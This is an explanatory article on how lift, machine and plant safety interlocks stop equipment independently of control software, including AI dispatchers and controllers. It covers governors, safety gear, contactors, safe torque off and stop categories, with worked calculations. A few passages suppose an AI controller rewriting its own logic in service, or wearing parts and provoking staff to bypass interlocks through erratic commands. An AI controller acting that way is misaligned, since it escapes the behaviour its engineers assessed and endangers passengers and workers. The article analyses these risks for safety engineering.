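# Whether software faults can defeat hardwired safety interlocks in AI-controlled lifts, machines and plants

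## Control, protection and what it means to defeat an interlock

A safety interlock is a device or circuit that prevents a machine from doing something dangerous, or stops it once it has begun. Lifts, industrial machines and process plants all have interlocks, and engineers have traditionally kept them separate from the equipment that controls normal operation, so that an error in one does not disable the other. That control equipment increasingly includes AI controllers, meaning control software whose commands come from a learned model or an AI agent. Whether such software can defeat an interlock depends mainly on how the interlock is built and how, if at all, the two are connected.

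If an AI dispatcher, the program that assigns lift cars to waiting passengers, orders a car built for 2 metres per second to travel at 4, the car's own controller may reject the order as out of range. Otherwise, the motor speeds up, and the moving car turns the overspeed governor, a device that senses excessive speed. Above a set limit, the governor opens the safety chain, a series circuit of switches that must all be closed before the motor and brake can receive power. The motor loses power, and the brake, which needs current to stay open, closes. If the car still gains speed, the governor triggers the safety gear, a mechanical brake that grips the guide rails. The dispatcher's order never reaches the governor, which responds only to the car's movement. Hong Kong's *Building (Lifts) Regulations* (1960) defined a governor as an automatic device that operates the safety gear above a predetermined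 speed, and the definition did not mention the controller.

### Two systems on one machine

The control system sets a machine's speed, position or temperature in normal use. A safety function brings the machine to a safe state when a specified danger appears, and an interlock is the hardware that carries out that function. In a chemical plant, the basic process control system regulates the process, and the safety instrumented system (SIS) shuts the plant down when pressure, level or temperature passes a limit.

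Guidance from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes the main standards in this field, gives several reasons for separating control from protection. It was republished in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008). If the same valve both regulates a flow and shuts it off in an emergency, a valve stuck open disables both functions. With a separate safety system, engineers can adjust the control program without following the stricter procedures for safety equipment, assessors have less to examine, and the plant does not have to lock down programming access to its ordinary controls. Separation matters more when the control software is a learned model that its owner retrains often, because a combined system would need a new safety assessment after each change that could affect protection.

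Designers generally give control and protection separate sensors, logic, final elements (the valves, brakes or switches that do the physical work) and wiring. If a tank's controller and its high-level trip share one level sensor, a single fault can both create a danger and remove the protection against it. When the sensor fails and reads too low, the controller opens the inlet valve and the tank fills, but the trip does nothing because it depends on the same false reading.

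Separate control and safety systems can still share some information. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, copying the safety sensor's reading to the control system through an isolator can be useful, because comparing the two systems' sensors can reveal a faulty one. The systems can also sometimes share a cabinet. Separation requires that neither a failure of the control system nor work on it, including changes to its program, can dangerously affect the safety system. An AI controller may therefore read everything the safety system measures without being able to stop it from acting.

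### Sensor, logic and final element

In its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute NIST divides a safety function in a process plant into sensors, a logic solver and final control elements. The same division fits a lift or a press. The IEC guidance gives the example of a function that closes a particular valve within five seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar. A transmitter measures the pressure, the logic compares it with the limit, and the valve closes. The time limit is part of the function, so a valve that takes a minute to close has failed.

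All three parts have to work. A blocked pressure line or a seized valve disables the function as completely as failed logic does, but much of the discussion of software and safety concentrates on the logic, because that is where computers have replaced relays.

The safe state is the condition in which the stated danger is gone. For many machines, this means standing still with the power off. For a plant, the designer has to specify which flows stop, which valves open and sometimes in what order. Cutting the steam to a heater to under a tenth of its normal flow within a minute may be enough for one process, while another needs a tight shut-off in seconds.

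Most safety functions follow a fail-safe rule that loss of power or a broken wire must itself stop the machine. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), which describes equipment protection in particle accelerators, uses the engineers' term "de-energize-to-trip". Current flows while conditions are safe, and the machine stops if the current is interrupted. A cut cable, a blown fuse or an open door switch each interrupts the current in a lift's safety chain. The rule also handles a class of software failure, because a controller that crashes and lets its outputs drop cannot hold the brake open.

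Relying on loss of power to trigger protection has limits. A relay contact that welds shut keeps the current flowing, as does a stray connection that bridges a switch, so designers add duplicate contacts and checks on them. Some functions, including many fire-fighting systems, need power to act. A broken wire can disable these without anyone noticing, and designers normally run their circuits in separate cables from those of the control system.

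### Hardwired, programmable and networked interlocks

An interlock is hardwired if the whole path from sensor to power cut consists of mechanical parts, switches, relays and wires, with no program anywhere in it. A relay circuit that takes its signal from a "smart" transmitter does not qualify, because the transmitter contains a small processor that runs a program. Software can create the conditions in which a hardwired interlock has to act, and it can wear out any parts the interlock shares with the control system, but it cannot change the rule by which the interlock acts.

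A programmable interlock works through a computer, usually a safety PLC, which is an industrial computer built and certified to run safety functions. The lift version is called PESSRAL (programmable electronic systems in safety-related applications for lifts). The *Design Code Addendum* from Hong Kong's lift regulator, the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), lists checks that such devices may perform, including whether the landing doors are closed and whether the overspeed governor has operated.

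Unlike relays, software does not wear out. Every software fault is therefore systematic, meaning that it is present from the moment someone specified or wrote the software and appears whenever the triggering conditions occur. Carrone illustrates this with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, when a number too large for its format shut down the active guidance unit. The standby unit, which ran identical software, had already shut down for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. Running a second copy of a program does not protect against its faults in the way that a second relay protects against random failure of the first.

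Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with higher levels permitting a lower rate of dangerous failures. The level applies to the complete function, from sensor to final element. Nobody can measure the failure rate of software directly, so for software the level determines how rigorous the development has to be.

A networked interlock is a programmable interlock with a data link to other equipment. NIST describes the older practice as stand-alone safety systems, physically and logically separate from the controls and with no connection to them. Some modern plants instead use an integrated control and safety system, which may be a single device from one vendor. The safety part must still meet the process-industry standard, IEC 61511. The link lets operators see the safety system's readings, but separation now depends on configuration and access rights,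 which people and programs can change, rather than on the absence of a cable.

### Where AI sits in buildings and plants

In December 2025 nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. The guidance sorts uses of AI by the Purdue model, a long-established scheme that ranks industrial equipment by its distance from the physical process.

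| Level | Equipment | Uses of AI in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors, valves | Source of data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process or line | Models that warn of early signs of equipment trouble |
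| 3 | Site-wide supervision and data archives | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for workflow, and joint analysis of plant and office data |

Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, while large language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, where they sometimes work on data exported from the plant. The agencies list established and potential uses together and give no counts, so the table shows where AI can be used, but not how common each use is. Most of the entries are advisory. The most important exception for interlocks is at level 1, where a learned model helps keep a process in a safe state and so comes close to performing a safety function.

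Buildings follow a similar pattern. NIST describes building automation systems that run heating, ventilation, lighting, fire equipment and door access, with local controllers adjusting the equipment when a sensor reading leaves its set range. On the Purdue scale, the lift dispatcher in the opening example would be at about level 2, since it supervises several cars, and each car's own controller would be at level 1. The governor and safety gear are not in the table. They are attached to the same car but are outside the control hierarchy and receive no commands from any level.

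An AI system's level in the control hierarchy is only a rough guide to what it can affect. A small model inside a level 1 controller may be able to do nothing except slow a pump. An AI agent on a business network could do far more if it held the credentials of an engineering workstation, the computer staff use to write and change controller programs, and if that workstation was also used for the safety PLC. Vendors are also building AI into the devices themselves, and CISA and its partners expect more equipment with AI features for engineering and modifying control. Some of this equipment may need an internet connection to work.

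### Four senses of defeat

To "defeat" an interlock can mean any of four events, and the evidence for each is different.

- The interlock is unable to act. Its sensor gives a false reading, its logic has stopped, or its final element has jammed, as with a shutdown valve that the control system also uses and that has stuck open.
- The interlock works, and the harm lies outside what it covers. A dispatcher that keeps every car away from a floor where someone has collapsed does harm at a speed to which no governor responds. A dosing program can poison a batch without exceeding any pressure limit.
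- Someone, or some program, rewrites the interlock. Its limit moves, or its output no longer depends on its input, and the device may appear healthy throughout. This requires a program in the path and a way to write to it.
- People take the interlock out of service. A technician bridges a door switch with a wire to finish a repair and leaves the wire in place. Not every bypass is misconduct: the IEC guidance allows for bypasses during testing and maintenance, with key locks or passwords to control them.

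Hardwiring prevents an interlock from being rewritten, but the other three ways of defeating it remain possible. An AI controller cannot fit a bridging wire itself, but it can influence the decision to fit one, for instance if its erratic commands trip the machine so often that staff lose patience with the interlock.

### Faults, intruders and self-modification

Control software can issue a dangerous command for several reasons. Carrone lists unsafe failures of software and hardware, changes made to the wrong version of a program, false sensor readings that the system accepts as true, and malicious code that may go unnoticed for a long time. For AI controllers, it helps to distinguish between faults, compromises and changes the controller makes itself.

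A fault is an unintended error, and it is unlikely to coincide with an interlock failure unless the two share a component or a cause. An intruder who has compromised the software can choose when to act and can try to reach the control system and the safety system together, so the assumption that the two systems fail independently no longer holds.

A self-made change is one that the software makes to its own parameters or logic while in service. Even if nobody intends harm, the machine then runs a different program from the one the engineers assessed, and any safety case that relied on the old behaviour is out of date. Model drift, which CISA lists among the risks of AI in plants, is a separate problem in which the model stays the same but its predictions get worse because the process has moved away from the training data.

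The governor in a lift shaft trips when the car moves too fast, whether the cause is a rounding error, an intruder or a model that retrained itself overnight. These distinctions begin to matter when the interlock shares a sensor, valve, processor or network with the software it guards against.

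## How a lift stops without its controller

Most lifts in tall buildings are traction lifts. Ropes run from the car over a grooved wheel, the traction sheave, and down to a counterweight that usually balances the car plus about half its rated load. A motor turns the sheave, and friction between the sheave and the ropes moves the car. In lifts whose motor speed follows the mains frequency, the supply keeps the car near its rated speed. In a modern drive, software sets the frequency, so a wrong command can make the motor run faster than the designer intended.

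The rules for stopping such a car come largely from the European standard EN 81-20 and its international counterpart, ISO 8100-1. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Lifts for the Transport of Persons and Goods* (2022) closely follows the 2019 edition of ISO 8100-1. Its clauses on cars that move with open doors match the EN 81-20 clauses quoted in Tanno's *Understanding the Requirements of the New EN-81 Standards with Respect to Speed*. BSI's *Lifts for the transport of persons and goods* (2026) replaced EN 81-20 in June 2026, and European countries have until June 2029 to withdraw conflicting national standards. The new edition does not apply to lifts installed before it.

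### An overspeeding car, step by step

Suppose the drive of a lift rated at 2.5 metres per second (m/s) starts to run a descending car too fast. A wire rope attached to the car runs over the wheel of the overspeed governor and around a weighted pulley that keeps it taut. The moving car pulls the rope, which turns the wheel, so the governor follows the car's real speed even if the controller's speed sensor is wrong. Cooper's *A History of the Lift Safety Gear* credits Charles Otis with inventing the "fly ball" governor in 1878. In that design, weights on the spinning wheel swing outwards as the speed rises.

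The governor, or another device that measures speed, first opens an electrical switch in the safety chain. In lifts rated above 1 m/s, the switch must open before the car reaches the speed at which the governor grips its rope, and it must work in both directions of travel. Andrew (2023), in *Uncontrolled Overspeed*, gives the usual setting as about 10 per cent above rated speed, which is 2.75 m/s here.

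The motor's supply runs through two contactors, heavy relays with their contacts in series, so either one can cut the power alone. When the safety chain opens, the contactors' coils lose current and the contacts spring apart. If one contactor sticks closed, a monitoring circuit must block the lift by its next change of direction.

The car would coast without power, so the machine brake has to stop it. When the chain opens, two independent devices also cut the current that holds the brake off, and springs or weights press the brake onto a drum or disc coupled to the sheave. An overspeeding car can turn the motor into a generator, so designers must ensure that the motor cannot feed the brake coil directly. The brake alone must be able to stop a car descending at rated speed with 125 per cent of its rated load.

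If the brake fails and the car gains more speed, the governor grips its own rope. The car is still descending, so the held rope pulls a lever on the car, which forces the jaws of the safety gear against the guide rails. In a progressive safety gear, the type that faster lifts use, the jaws slide along the rails with a controlled force until the car stops. A separate switch on the car opens the safety chain by the time the gear operates. Someone has to raise the car to release the gear, and a competent maintenance person has to return the lift to service, because switching the main power off and on does not do so.

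| Step | Speed in a lift rated at 2.5 m/s | Program in the path of a conventional lift? |
|---|---|---|
| Drive regulates the motor | Up to about 2.6 m/s | Yes |
| Governor switch opens the safety chain | Typically about 2.75 m/s | No |
| Contactors drop out and the brake closes | Directly afterwards | No |
| Governor grips its rope | Between 2.875 and 3.225 m/s | No |
| Safety gear grips the rails | Directly afterwards | No |

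The third row depends on the design. The Bureau of Indian Standards also accepts a drive with safe torque off (STO), which prevents the drive from turning the motor, if the function meets SIL 3 and tolerates one hardware fault. Another permitted design keeps one contactor and adds a device that blocks the current inside the drive and a monitor that checks the blocking at every stop. Neither the device nor the monitor has to be a safety circuit, but the designer must show that the design is comparable to two contactors. In this design, a fault in the drive could disable the blocking, and the remaining contactor would have to cut the power alone.

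The devices in the last two rows have stayed mechanical the longest. Cooper quotes a 1970 British standard that barred any safety gear from depending on an electric circuit to operate, and the 2022 Indian text still bars electrical tripping. ISO's *Lifts for the transport of persons and goods* (2026) adds requirements for tripping the gear electrically, which allows for electronic governors.

### The trip window and the stopping distance

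For progressive safety gear in a lift rated above 1 m/s, the speed at which the governor grips its rope must lie within this window, where v is the rated speed in metres per second:

1.15v ≤ trip speed < 1.25v + 0.25/v

At 2.5 m/s the lower limit is 1.15 × 2.5 = 2.875 m/s. The upper limit is 3.125 + 0.1 = 3.225 m/s, or 129 per cent of rated speed. The second term raises the upper limit proportionally more for slower lifts, to 150 per cent of rated speed at 1 m/s but barely above 125 per cent at 10 m/s. Andrew gives the upper limit as 125 per cent, which is a fair approximation only for fast lifts.

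The Bureau of Indian Standards recommends a setting close to the upper limit for lifts above 1 m/s, and a calculation with masses from Andrew's paper suggests a reason. The empty car's mass equals its rated load, and the counterweight balances half that load. Ignoring friction and the machine's inertia, a full car with no power and no brake accelerates downwards at about 1.4 m/s². From 2.75 m/s, it reaches 2.875 m/s in under a tenth of a second and 3.225 m/s in about a third of a second. The higher setting therefore gives the machine brake more time to act before the safety gear does.

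The safety gear has to slow a free-falling car carrying its rated load at an average of 0.2 to 1 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so a car moving at 3.225 m/s stops in 10.4 ÷ (2 × 1.96) = 2.65 m at 0.2 g and 10.4 ÷ (2 × 9.81) = 0.53 m at 1 g.

These distances are measured from the moment the jaws grip. A mechanical governor can grip only at certain points on its wheel, and up to 250 mm of rope may pass between points. Over that distance, a car in free fall could accelerate from 3.225 to about 3.9 m/s, while the runaway car in the calculation above, with its ropes intact, would reach only about 3.3 m/s. Major's *EN 81:20/50 as a Key Driver for Technological Innovation* lists these fixed trip points among the drawbacks of mechanical governors, along with wear and contamination by debris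 and lubricant. Major, a former managing director at a lift component supplier, was arguing for electronic replacements, though he also called the mechanical system highly reliable.

A faulty drive or a failed brake leaves the ropes intact, so the counterweight still carries much of the car's weight and more of the jaws' grip goes into slowing the car than in free fall. By Andrew's equations, a gear set for 0.3 g in free fall stops a fully loaded car on intact ropes at about 0.6 g. For a gear set at the 0.2 g minimum, they give about 0.55 g, which shortens the stop from 2.65 m to just under a metre.

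The jaws grip with the same force whether the car is full or nearly empty, so a person travelling alone stops much harder. If a gear decelerates a full car in free fall at 1 g, Andrew's formula gives between 2.25 and 3 g for an empty one. (He prints 3 to 4.2 g because of an algebra error.) Andrew concludes that the safety gear is indispensable when the ropes fail but a poor way to stop an overspeeding car whose ropes are sound.

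He suggests adding a rope brake, which would clamp the suspension ropes at about 12 per cent overspeed, acting between the machine brake and the safety gear. It would stop the car more gently at any load, but it would not help if the ropes had broken.

Hydraulic lifts, which use a fluid-driven ram to raise and lower the car, can instead use a rupture valve at the cylinder. The valve closes by the time the car is descending 0.3 m/s faster than its rated speed.

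### Doors and landings

Each landing door has a lock with an electrical contact that closes only when the lock has engaged, and the car door also has a contact. These contacts are all in the safety chain and guard against a command to start while a door is open.

Lifts move with open doors in one situation. As people step in and out, the ropes stretch or shorten slightly, and the control system corrects the car's height at low speed. To allow this, a circuit bridges the door contacts while the car is within the unlocking zone, a short distance above and below the landing. Inside that zone, the door contacts no longer prevent a wrong command from moving the car.

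Protection against unintended car movement covers the gap. The European clause that Tanno quotes requires it to deal with any single failure of the lift machine or the drive control system, so it explicitly covers the controller. A device must detect the movement by the time the car leaves the unlocking zone, which Tanno puts at 150 to 200 mm from the floor. It must then stop the car within 1.2 m of the landing and leave at least 1 m of clear height in the opening, which should give someone half out of the car room to avoid being crushed.

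Tanno doubts that every installation can meet the 1.2 m limit, because the sensor, the circuit, the solenoid and the stopping device each add a delay. A calculation supports his doubt. With the masses used above, an empty car with no brake accelerates upwards at about 0.2 g. If a device detects the movement at 200 mm and the brake engages 0.3 seconds later, the car needs an average deceleration of 0.17 g to stop within the limit. If the delay is 0.5 seconds, it needs 0.57 g.

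The clause excludes failures of the ropes and of the traction sheave, and it counts a sudden loss of friction as a sheave failure. Tanno questions that exclusion. He notes that the drafters relied on design rules for traction and on maintenance to catch worn ropes, but designers and maintenance companies do not always follow them.

### The ends of the shaft

If the controller has the wrong position for the car, it may drive the car past the top or bottom floor. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Electric Traction Lifts* (2000), since superseded by the 2022 standard, required slowdown and stopping switches at both ends of the car's travel that could stop the car from any speed reached in normal operation. A 2012 amendment required those switches to act independently of both the operating device and the final limit switches.

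A final limit switch sits just beyond each end floor. If the car overruns the floor, the switch opens the safety chain before the car or counterweight reaches its buffer. Major describes newer lifts in which certified electronics replace these mechanical switches.

Buffers are springs or oil-filled cylinders in the pit, under both the car and the counterweight. Those under the counterweight matter when the car goes too high, because the counterweight lands as the car overruns the top floor. In a lift rated at 2.5 m/s they have to be of a type that absorbs energy, usually oil, with a stroke of at least 0.0674v², or 0.42 m. That is the distance needed to stop at 1 g from 115 per cent of rated speed, the lowest speed at which the governor may grip. From the top of the governor's window the same stop would take 0.53 m, so a buffer with the minimum stroke would have to stop the car or counterweight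 harder than 1 g. (Above 2.5 m/s, designers may shorten the stroke if a monitoring device checks that the car is slowing.)

A related device, a timer, limits how long the motor may run. It cuts the power within 45 seconds, or sooner in a short shaft, if the motor fails to turn after a start command or if an obstacle stops the descending car or counterweight and the ropes slip on the sheave. This protects against a controller that keeps commanding a stuck lift to move.

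### Cars that overspeed upwards

A counterweight that balances half the rated load outweighs any car carrying less than that, so the car runs upwards if the brake fails. Ignoring friction and the machine's inertia, an empty car accelerating at 0.2 g would pass 10 m/s after 30 m. The counterweight then hits its buffers and the car continues upwards under its own momentum. Andrew reports incidents over several decades in which cars struck the slab at the top of the shaft, seriously injuring or killing passengers. He explains how such accidents happen, but he names none of them and gives no count, so his account doesn't show how often they occur.

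The 1970 British standard that Cooper quotes did not allow the car's safety gear to stop an ascending car. It required an overspeed governor to open the motor and brake circuits when the car rose too fast, and any gear meant to stop a rising car had to be on the counterweight. Without counterweight gear, only the machine brake could hold the car. Cooper traces the general European requirement for protection against upward runaway to the 1998 edition of EN 81-1, as amended in 2009. A lift built to older rules may therefore have no second means of stopping an upward runaway unless someone has added one.

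Current rules require a device that detects upward overspeed and stops the car, or at least slows it to the speed for which the counterweight's buffer was designed. It protects against a command that drives the car up too fast, as the governor and safety gear do when the car is driven down too fast. The device may act on the car, the counterweight, the ropes, the sheave or its shaft. It may not rely on any part that controls or stops the lift in normal use, unless that part has built-in redundancy and monitors itself.

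### Four wrong commands

Between them, an AI dispatcher and the drive controller, which decides how the car moves, could issue the four wrong commands below.

| Wrong command | Device that answers it | Device behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel too fast | Governor switch, acting through the safety chain and machine brake | Safety gear when descending; upward overspeed protection when ascending |
| Go past the top floor | Stopping switches, then the final limit switch, acting through the machine brake | Counterweight buffer |
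| Move with doors open | Door contacts, which keep power from the motor and brake | Protection against unintended movement |
| Reverse repeatedly | None | None |

In the last case the car stays below its rated speed and between the end floors on each trip, with the doors shut, so every switch in the safety chain remains closed. None of the devices counts journeys, checks that a passenger arrives, or measures how sharply the car starts and stops in normal running. The dispatcher could cause these trips by continually reassigning a car between two calls, even if the drive has no fault.

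Repeated reversals also wear the hardware. The machine brake closes at every stop, and in the permitted design with a single contactor, that contactor has to release before each change of direction. Commands that trip no interlock can therefore wear parts that the interlocks depend on.

### One brake behind several devices

The governor switch, the door contacts and the final limit switches are separate devices, but they all stop the car by cutting the current to the same motor and machine brake. Designers may also use that brake to stop the car in cases of upward overspeed and unintended movement. Elevator World's *Revision of the Indian Standards on Passenger and Goods Lifts, Part 1* explains that, for upward overspeed, the brake must have redundancy and assured self-monitoring. A single brake can then be the last means of stopping a car that runs upwards or leaves a landing with its doors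 open.

For redundancy, designers install at least two sets of every mechanical part that applies the braking force. If one set fails, the other must still slow, stop and hold a fully loaded car going down or an empty one going up. Tanno argues that this margin can vanish unnoticed. He writes that in many lifts, the people responsible do not know whether normal stops already use all the brakes, which would leave no spare.

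Self-monitoring catches only some of these failures. The Bureau of Indian Standards allows it to check either that the brake lifts and drops correctly or that it exerts enough force. Oily pads can lift and drop correctly, so only a force check would reveal the problem. The check may also run inside the lift's own controller, where a software fault that skipped it would leave the brake working for the time being but remove the warning that it had begun to fail. ISO's 2026 edition revises the rules on the machine brake's performance and monitoring.

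Every brake that acts on the machine also depends on friction between the ropes and the sheave. If the ropes slip, the car can keep moving while the sheave stands still, and Tanno points out that adding more brakes to the sheave would not stop it. A rope brake or a safety gear on the rails would still work because neither needs the sheave. In a controller fault, the parts most likely to fail together with the normal drive are the ropes, the sheave and the machine brake, because every journey uses all of them.

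The lift standards handle such dependence partly by assumption. Under the Indian standard, designers need not consider the failure of an electric safety device or type-tested safety component that meets all its requirements. The standard also assumes that owners keep components in good repair. Both assumptions hold only as long as someone inspects the lift.

### What inspection tests

ISO's list of tests on an installed lift covers the brakes, traction, safety gear, buffers, upward overspeed protection and protection against unintended movement. The lift has to be designed so that an inspector can safely trip the governor at a speed below its normal setting and test each set of brake parts from outside the shaft. An adjustable governor is sealed, so changing its setting breaks the seal.

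Full-force tests wear out the safety gear. According to Tanno, the European component standard requires one set of friction parts to withstand three test stops in lifts rated up to 4 m/s, and two in faster lifts. The acceptance test uses up one of these stops, and a witness test sometimes uses up another. Tanno reports that gear from one supplier, Atwell International, made 121 drops at a 2007 trade fair without losing performance, but that demonstration covered only one product.

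Inspectors therefore usually test the gear in service with an empty car at reduced speed. This shows that the governor rope, lever and jaws still work together, but not how a full car would stop from 3.2 m/s.

Routine maintenance may be even more cursory. Tanno writes that lift engineers have an average of 12 minutes for their checks, though he gives no source. If the figure is roughly right, engineers have little time to measure braking force or examine the sheave grooves, where the failures described above develop.

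### Accidents that defeated the safety gear

The upward runaways that Andrew describes show most clearly what the older devices could not prevent. The car's safety gear did not act upwards, and the final limit switch could only trigger a brake that had already failed. The buffers stopped the counterweight, but the car kept rising until it struck the slab.

Cooper describes one case in which a single event disabled the safety gear. In July 1945 an aircraft struck the Empire State Building in New York and cut both the hoisting ropes and the governor rope of a descending lift. The governor could no longer pull the safety gear onto the rails, and the car fell. Its operator, who was alone in it, survived. Present rules require a switch to stop the motor when a governor rope breaks, but stopping the motor does not stop a car that has lost its hoisting ropes.

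According to Cooper's source, a 1945 address about the lift pioneer Elisha Otis, this was the only known fall of an Otis traction lift. That claim covers only one manufacturer up to 1945, and it does not count upward runaways or movement with open doors.

Otis's gear, which he demonstrated in 1853 by having the hoisting rope cut while he stood on the platform, needed no governor rope. Tension in the hoisting rope held the gear off, and springs on the car applied it as soon as that tension was lost. It could not stop a car that ran too fast on intact ropes, so the governor became necessary. Andrew proposes reviving the older trigger for broken ropes and leaving all other overspeed to a certified rope brake. He says this would first require an enormous amount of analysis and testing, including finding a way to test the gear without entering the shaft.

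## How machines and plants stop without their controller

Most factory machines have a circuit that works like a lift's safety chain, in which a break anywhere stops the motor. The steps needed after that vary more than they do in lifts. A robot arm can keep moving and hit someone after its motors lose power, and a steam turbine that loses its load speeds up until a valve shuts off the steam. Designers therefore use several kinds of stop, and each has to work even while the control system is commanding the equipment to keep running.

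### One button, two channels

Siemens' *Emergency stop with monitored start in Category 4 according to EN 954-1* (2005) describes an emergency stop that uses no software. Pressing the red button opens two contacts, each in a separate circuit, or channel, to a safety relay. The relay powers the coils of two contactors only while both channels are closed. As in a lift, the contactors' main contacts are in series between the mains and the motor.

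When someone presses the emergency stop button, a rigid linkage forces both contacts apart, so opening them does not depend on a spring. The safety relay drops out, the coils of both contactors lose current, and the contactors open. The motor then has no supply, although the controller may still be commanding it to run.

Releasing the button does not restart the machine. Someone has to press a separate start button, and the relay switches on only if both button contacts are closed and both contactors are open. The relay checks each contactor through an extra contact, called a read-back contact, which a mechanical link keeps open whenever the main contacts are closed.

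The manual *Example Applications*, which covers programmable safety modules, also requires the operator to press and release the start button, so a button jammed in the pressed position cannot restart the machine. An ordinary PLC controls the contactors in that circuit, but it can close them only after the safety module has switched on their 24-volt supply. An AI controller in the PLC's place could stop the motor at any time, but it could not start the motor or keep it running without that supply.

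An ordinary PLC can also provide a second way to stop. In an example from *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a safety module monitors switches on two guard doors and cuts the power when either opens. The PLC that runs the machine reads a second set of contacts on the same doors and can cut the power through its own relay. A fault in the PLC could disable this second route but not the safety module's.

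Siemens classes the emergency stop as a supplementary function, not a means of reducing risk. It works only if a person notices the danger and reaches the button in time, which is unlikely with a fast robot. Door switches and light barriers, which trigger automatically, are the main protection on such machines.

### A welded contact and a broken wire

Contacts that switch heavy currents can weld together. If a machine has only one contactor and its contacts weld, the motor keeps running when someone presses the emergency stop. Pilz's *Function of safety relay* puts the life of an ordinary contactor at about a million operations, or three to five years at 600 to 1,000 operations a day. Pilz sells safety relays, so it has an interest in how ordinary contactors compare.

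Suppose one of the two contactors in the Siemens circuit welds shut while the motor is running. Nothing changes at first, because the contactor was already closed. When someone next presses the stop button, the other contactor opens and the motor stops. The welded contactor stays closed, so its read-back contact stays open, and the start button has no effect until someone replaces the welded contactor.

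If a wire to the button breaks, that channel loses current just as if someone had pressed the button, and the motor stops. A break in the wire to a contactor's coil also stops it. A break in the read-back circuit has no effect until the next stop, after which the machine will not restart. None of these faults leaves the machine running when it should stop.

Short circuits are more dangerous than broken wires because they can carry current past an open contact. If a short bridges one of the button's contacts, the other channel still stops the motor, and the relay blocks the restart because only one channel opened. *Example Applications* describes a module that also detects a short between the two channels' wires.

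The circuit fails if the second contactor welds before anyone has operated the first. Hauke and colleagues warn that faults that accumulate between operations can defeat such circuits, so someone has to operate them regularly. Siemens assumes a weekly test of the button. In one of Hauke's examples, staff press each button at least once a year, while the contactors switch about twice a month when the machine starts.

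In another of their examples, a monitoring module checks whether the main contacts of a single contactor have welded. If the contactor fails to open, the module trips the upstream circuit breaker. That breaker needs regular manual testing because it may otherwise go years without operating.

Siemens' contactors open only for an emergency stop, about 52 times a year, so they would take thousands of years to reach a million operations. But if a design uses the same contactors for ordinary starts and stops, an AI controller that switches the motor hundreds of times a day could wear out both within a few years, as it could in a lift by repeatedly reversing it.

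### Braking before the power goes

Cutting the power is often not the quickest way to stop a moving machine. The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three stop categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the machine's motors and other actuators at once. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial electrical equipment, describes this as an uncontrolled stop.
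- Category 1 keeps the power on while the drives brake the machine, then removes it once the machine has stopped.
- Category 2 brakes the machine in the same way but leaves the power on, so the motors can hold its position.

According to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL, the standard says emergency stops must be category 0 or 1 and must override all other functions in every operating mode. Category 2 does not qualify because it leaves the motors powered, so a later wrong command could move the machine.

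Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains the difference between category 0 and category 1 stops for a robot arm. In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path until it has stopped, and then loses power. If a person or an obstacle is just beside the path, category 1 may be safer even if the arm takes longer to stop.

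But a category 1 stop relies on the drive still having power and braking correctly. A timer limits the harm if the drive fails to brake. SEW-Eurodrive's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* equates category 1 with a drive function called SS1-t, in which the drive starts to brake and a timer removes the motor's torque after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has slowed.

The length of the delay affects how far a machine can travel after a fault. A carriage moving at 2 m/s that brakes evenly to a stop in half a second travels 0.5 m. If a drive fault prevents braking and the carriage keeps its speed, it travels 1 m in the half-second before the timer acts, and then coasts. It would travel further if the fault made the drive accelerate. The distance to a guard has to be based on the faulty case.

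### What safe torque off removes

A variable-speed drive converts the mains supply to direct current, stores some of it on an internal circuit called the DC bus, and switches transistors on and off to produce the rotating magnetic field that turns the motor. Safe torque off (STO) stops the transistors from producing that field. The mains and the DC bus stay live, as Schneider Electric points out, so STO alone does not make the drive safe for an electrician to open.

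Safe torque off (STO) has replaced contactors in many machines because it has no moving parts that can weld together. According to SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety concept*, STO works in any operating mode and with any parameter settings, and an external safety relay can trigger it. Control software that corrupts the settings of such a drive should therefore not be able to disable STO.

ABB's *Safe torque off function* describes a drive that compares its two safe torque off (STO) channels and trips if they are in different states. A fault can still go undetected in a drive that rarely uses STO, so ABB requires a proof test at least once a month in the most demanding applications and at least once every 12 months at SIL 2. Some drives receive the STO request over a data network instead of through wires, so the request passes through software.

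Without torque, a motor can neither drive nor brake a load. A heavy roller or fan coasts until friction stops it, possibly for minutes. If the drive was slowing the load when STO acted, that braking ends too. A machine with a lot of momentum therefore usually needs a category 1 stop, with STO only at the end, or a separate mechanical brake.

A motionless hanging load can start to fall when safe torque off (STO) acts, because STO removes the motor torque that was holding it up. Schneider Electric's *Requirements for Using the Safety-Related Function STO* warns that the power stage shuts off immediately, while the holding brake takes time to close. Without friction or motor inertia, a load would fall about 5 cm in 0.1 seconds and reach about 1 m/s. After 0.2 seconds it would have fallen about 20 cm and be moving at about 2 m/s, and the brake would then have to stop it as well as hold it.

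Schneider Electric says that only a suitable external brake can serve as the safety measure when a machine has to keep a load suspended. ABB's *Typical safety functions* lists safe brake control for cranes, hoists and lifts. With this function, the drive sends the mechanical brake a separate safe signal.

### Overspeed in steam turbines

A steam turbine's governor is the controller that regulates speed by adjusting the steam valves. Unlike a lift's overspeed governor, it is part of the control system. A separate overspeed trip provides the safety function by shutting off the steam.

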